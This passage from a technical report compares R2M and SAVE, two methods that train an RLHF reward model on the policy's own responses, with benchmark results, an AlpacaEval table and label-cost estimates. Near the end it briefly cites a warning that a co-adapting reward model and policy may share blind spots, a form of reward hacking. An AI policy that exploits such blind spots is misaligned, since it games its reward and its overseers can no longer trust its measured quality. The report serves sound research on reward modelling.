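R2M beat the fixed reward model by 2.9 to 6.3 points. Updating only the output layer improved chat results but worsened summaries, so repeated self-labelling is not reliably useful by itself. Adding the policy's vectors without training the new parts also worsened results, about as much as adding random noise did. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% after training with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with Llama-3. The training prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so accuracy on other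 kinds of prompt may have risen less.

The other method, SAVE (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *The Flip Side of RLHF*, 2026), adds an output to the reward model that predicts the policy's average reward for each prompt. Responses that score above this prediction, the anchor, count as good, and those below it count as bad. Training moves the scores of the two groups further from the anchor. It leaves out responses that score close to the anchor at first, then gradually includes them.

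Suppose two equally correct answers score 4.1 and 3.9, with the anchor at 4.0. A method that always pairs the highest score with the lowest would push their scores further apart, and the reward model might learn to score answers by some trivial difference in wording. SAVE discards both answers, at least early in training.

Wang, Wu and colleagues applied SAVE to a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that averaged 76.0% on six benchmarks. SAVE raised the average to 76.7% when Qwen2.5-3B wrote the responses and to 77.3% when the stronger Qwen3-4B did. Further training on a fixed set of labelled pairs gave 76.4%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as R2M does but without the policy's vectors, left the average almost unchanged, at 76.0% and 76.1%.

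The method failed badly when it used the group's actual average reward as the anchor instead of the predicted one, and the reward model's benchmark average fell to about 69%. This is surprising because the predicted anchor is learned from that same average. The prediction is presumably less noisy than an average over a few samples, but a method that depends so heavily on this detail could easily fail in another setting.

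The improved reward model helped the policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. These scores are not comparable with those from the earlier experiments, which used an older reference model and an older judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 50.0 |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| GRPO with R2M | 17.5 | 52.0 |
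| GRPO with SAVE | 17.9 | 53.3 |
| GRPO with a fresh policy and SAVE's finished reward model | 20.2 | 54.2 |

The best results came from finishing the reward model first and then using it to train a new policy. This fits the finding on iterated RLHF that restarting from the base policy is the most robust choice. R2M's advantage over a fixed reward model was much smaller here, at 1.1 and 0.3 points, than the 3.1 and 6.1 points its developers reported with GRPO. The reward model, judge and one of the policies were different, but such a large drop in another team's test is a reason to treat the reported gains with caution.

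Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a reward model and a policy that keep adapting to each other may also develop the same blind spots. Outside labels can expose a shared mistake, but a reward model that learns only from its own scores lacks that check.

### Fresh labels or a larger reward model

None of these experiments varied both the size of the reward model and the freshness of its labels, so they don't directly measure how far one can replace the other. DeepMind's result is the best reason to think that fresh labels can provide much of the benefit of a larger reward model. All four schedules used reward models of about the same size, and the timing and choice of labels alone made a tenfold difference in the number of labels needed.

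Self-generated labels look like a much poorer substitute. SAVE raised its reward model's benchmark average by at most 1.3 points. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 tests described earlier, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 8.4 points more than the 0.6-billion one, although the benchmarks differed slightly from SAVE's. A developer who can download a stronger reward model will probably gain more from doing so than from training a weak one on its own labels.

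Fresh labels also have to come from a better judge than the reward model that learns from them. DeepMind's simulation used a larger reward model as the judge, so it shows a way to use a strong judge less often, but the method still needs one. This can still save a lot of labeling, since the small reward model scored 16 times as many responses as the judge did.

An AI judge could label 20,000 comparisons for less than $1,000, at roughly the price of GPT-4o's ratings for the Tülu 3 data. Human labels cost far more, and Dong and colleagues used a proxy for them throughout because open-source projects usually can't afford them. Human raters would also slow training down, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means stopping more than 300 times for people to compare answers. Larger batches would mean fewer stops, but the reward model would spend longer judging responses from a policy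 that had changed since the reward model was last updated.
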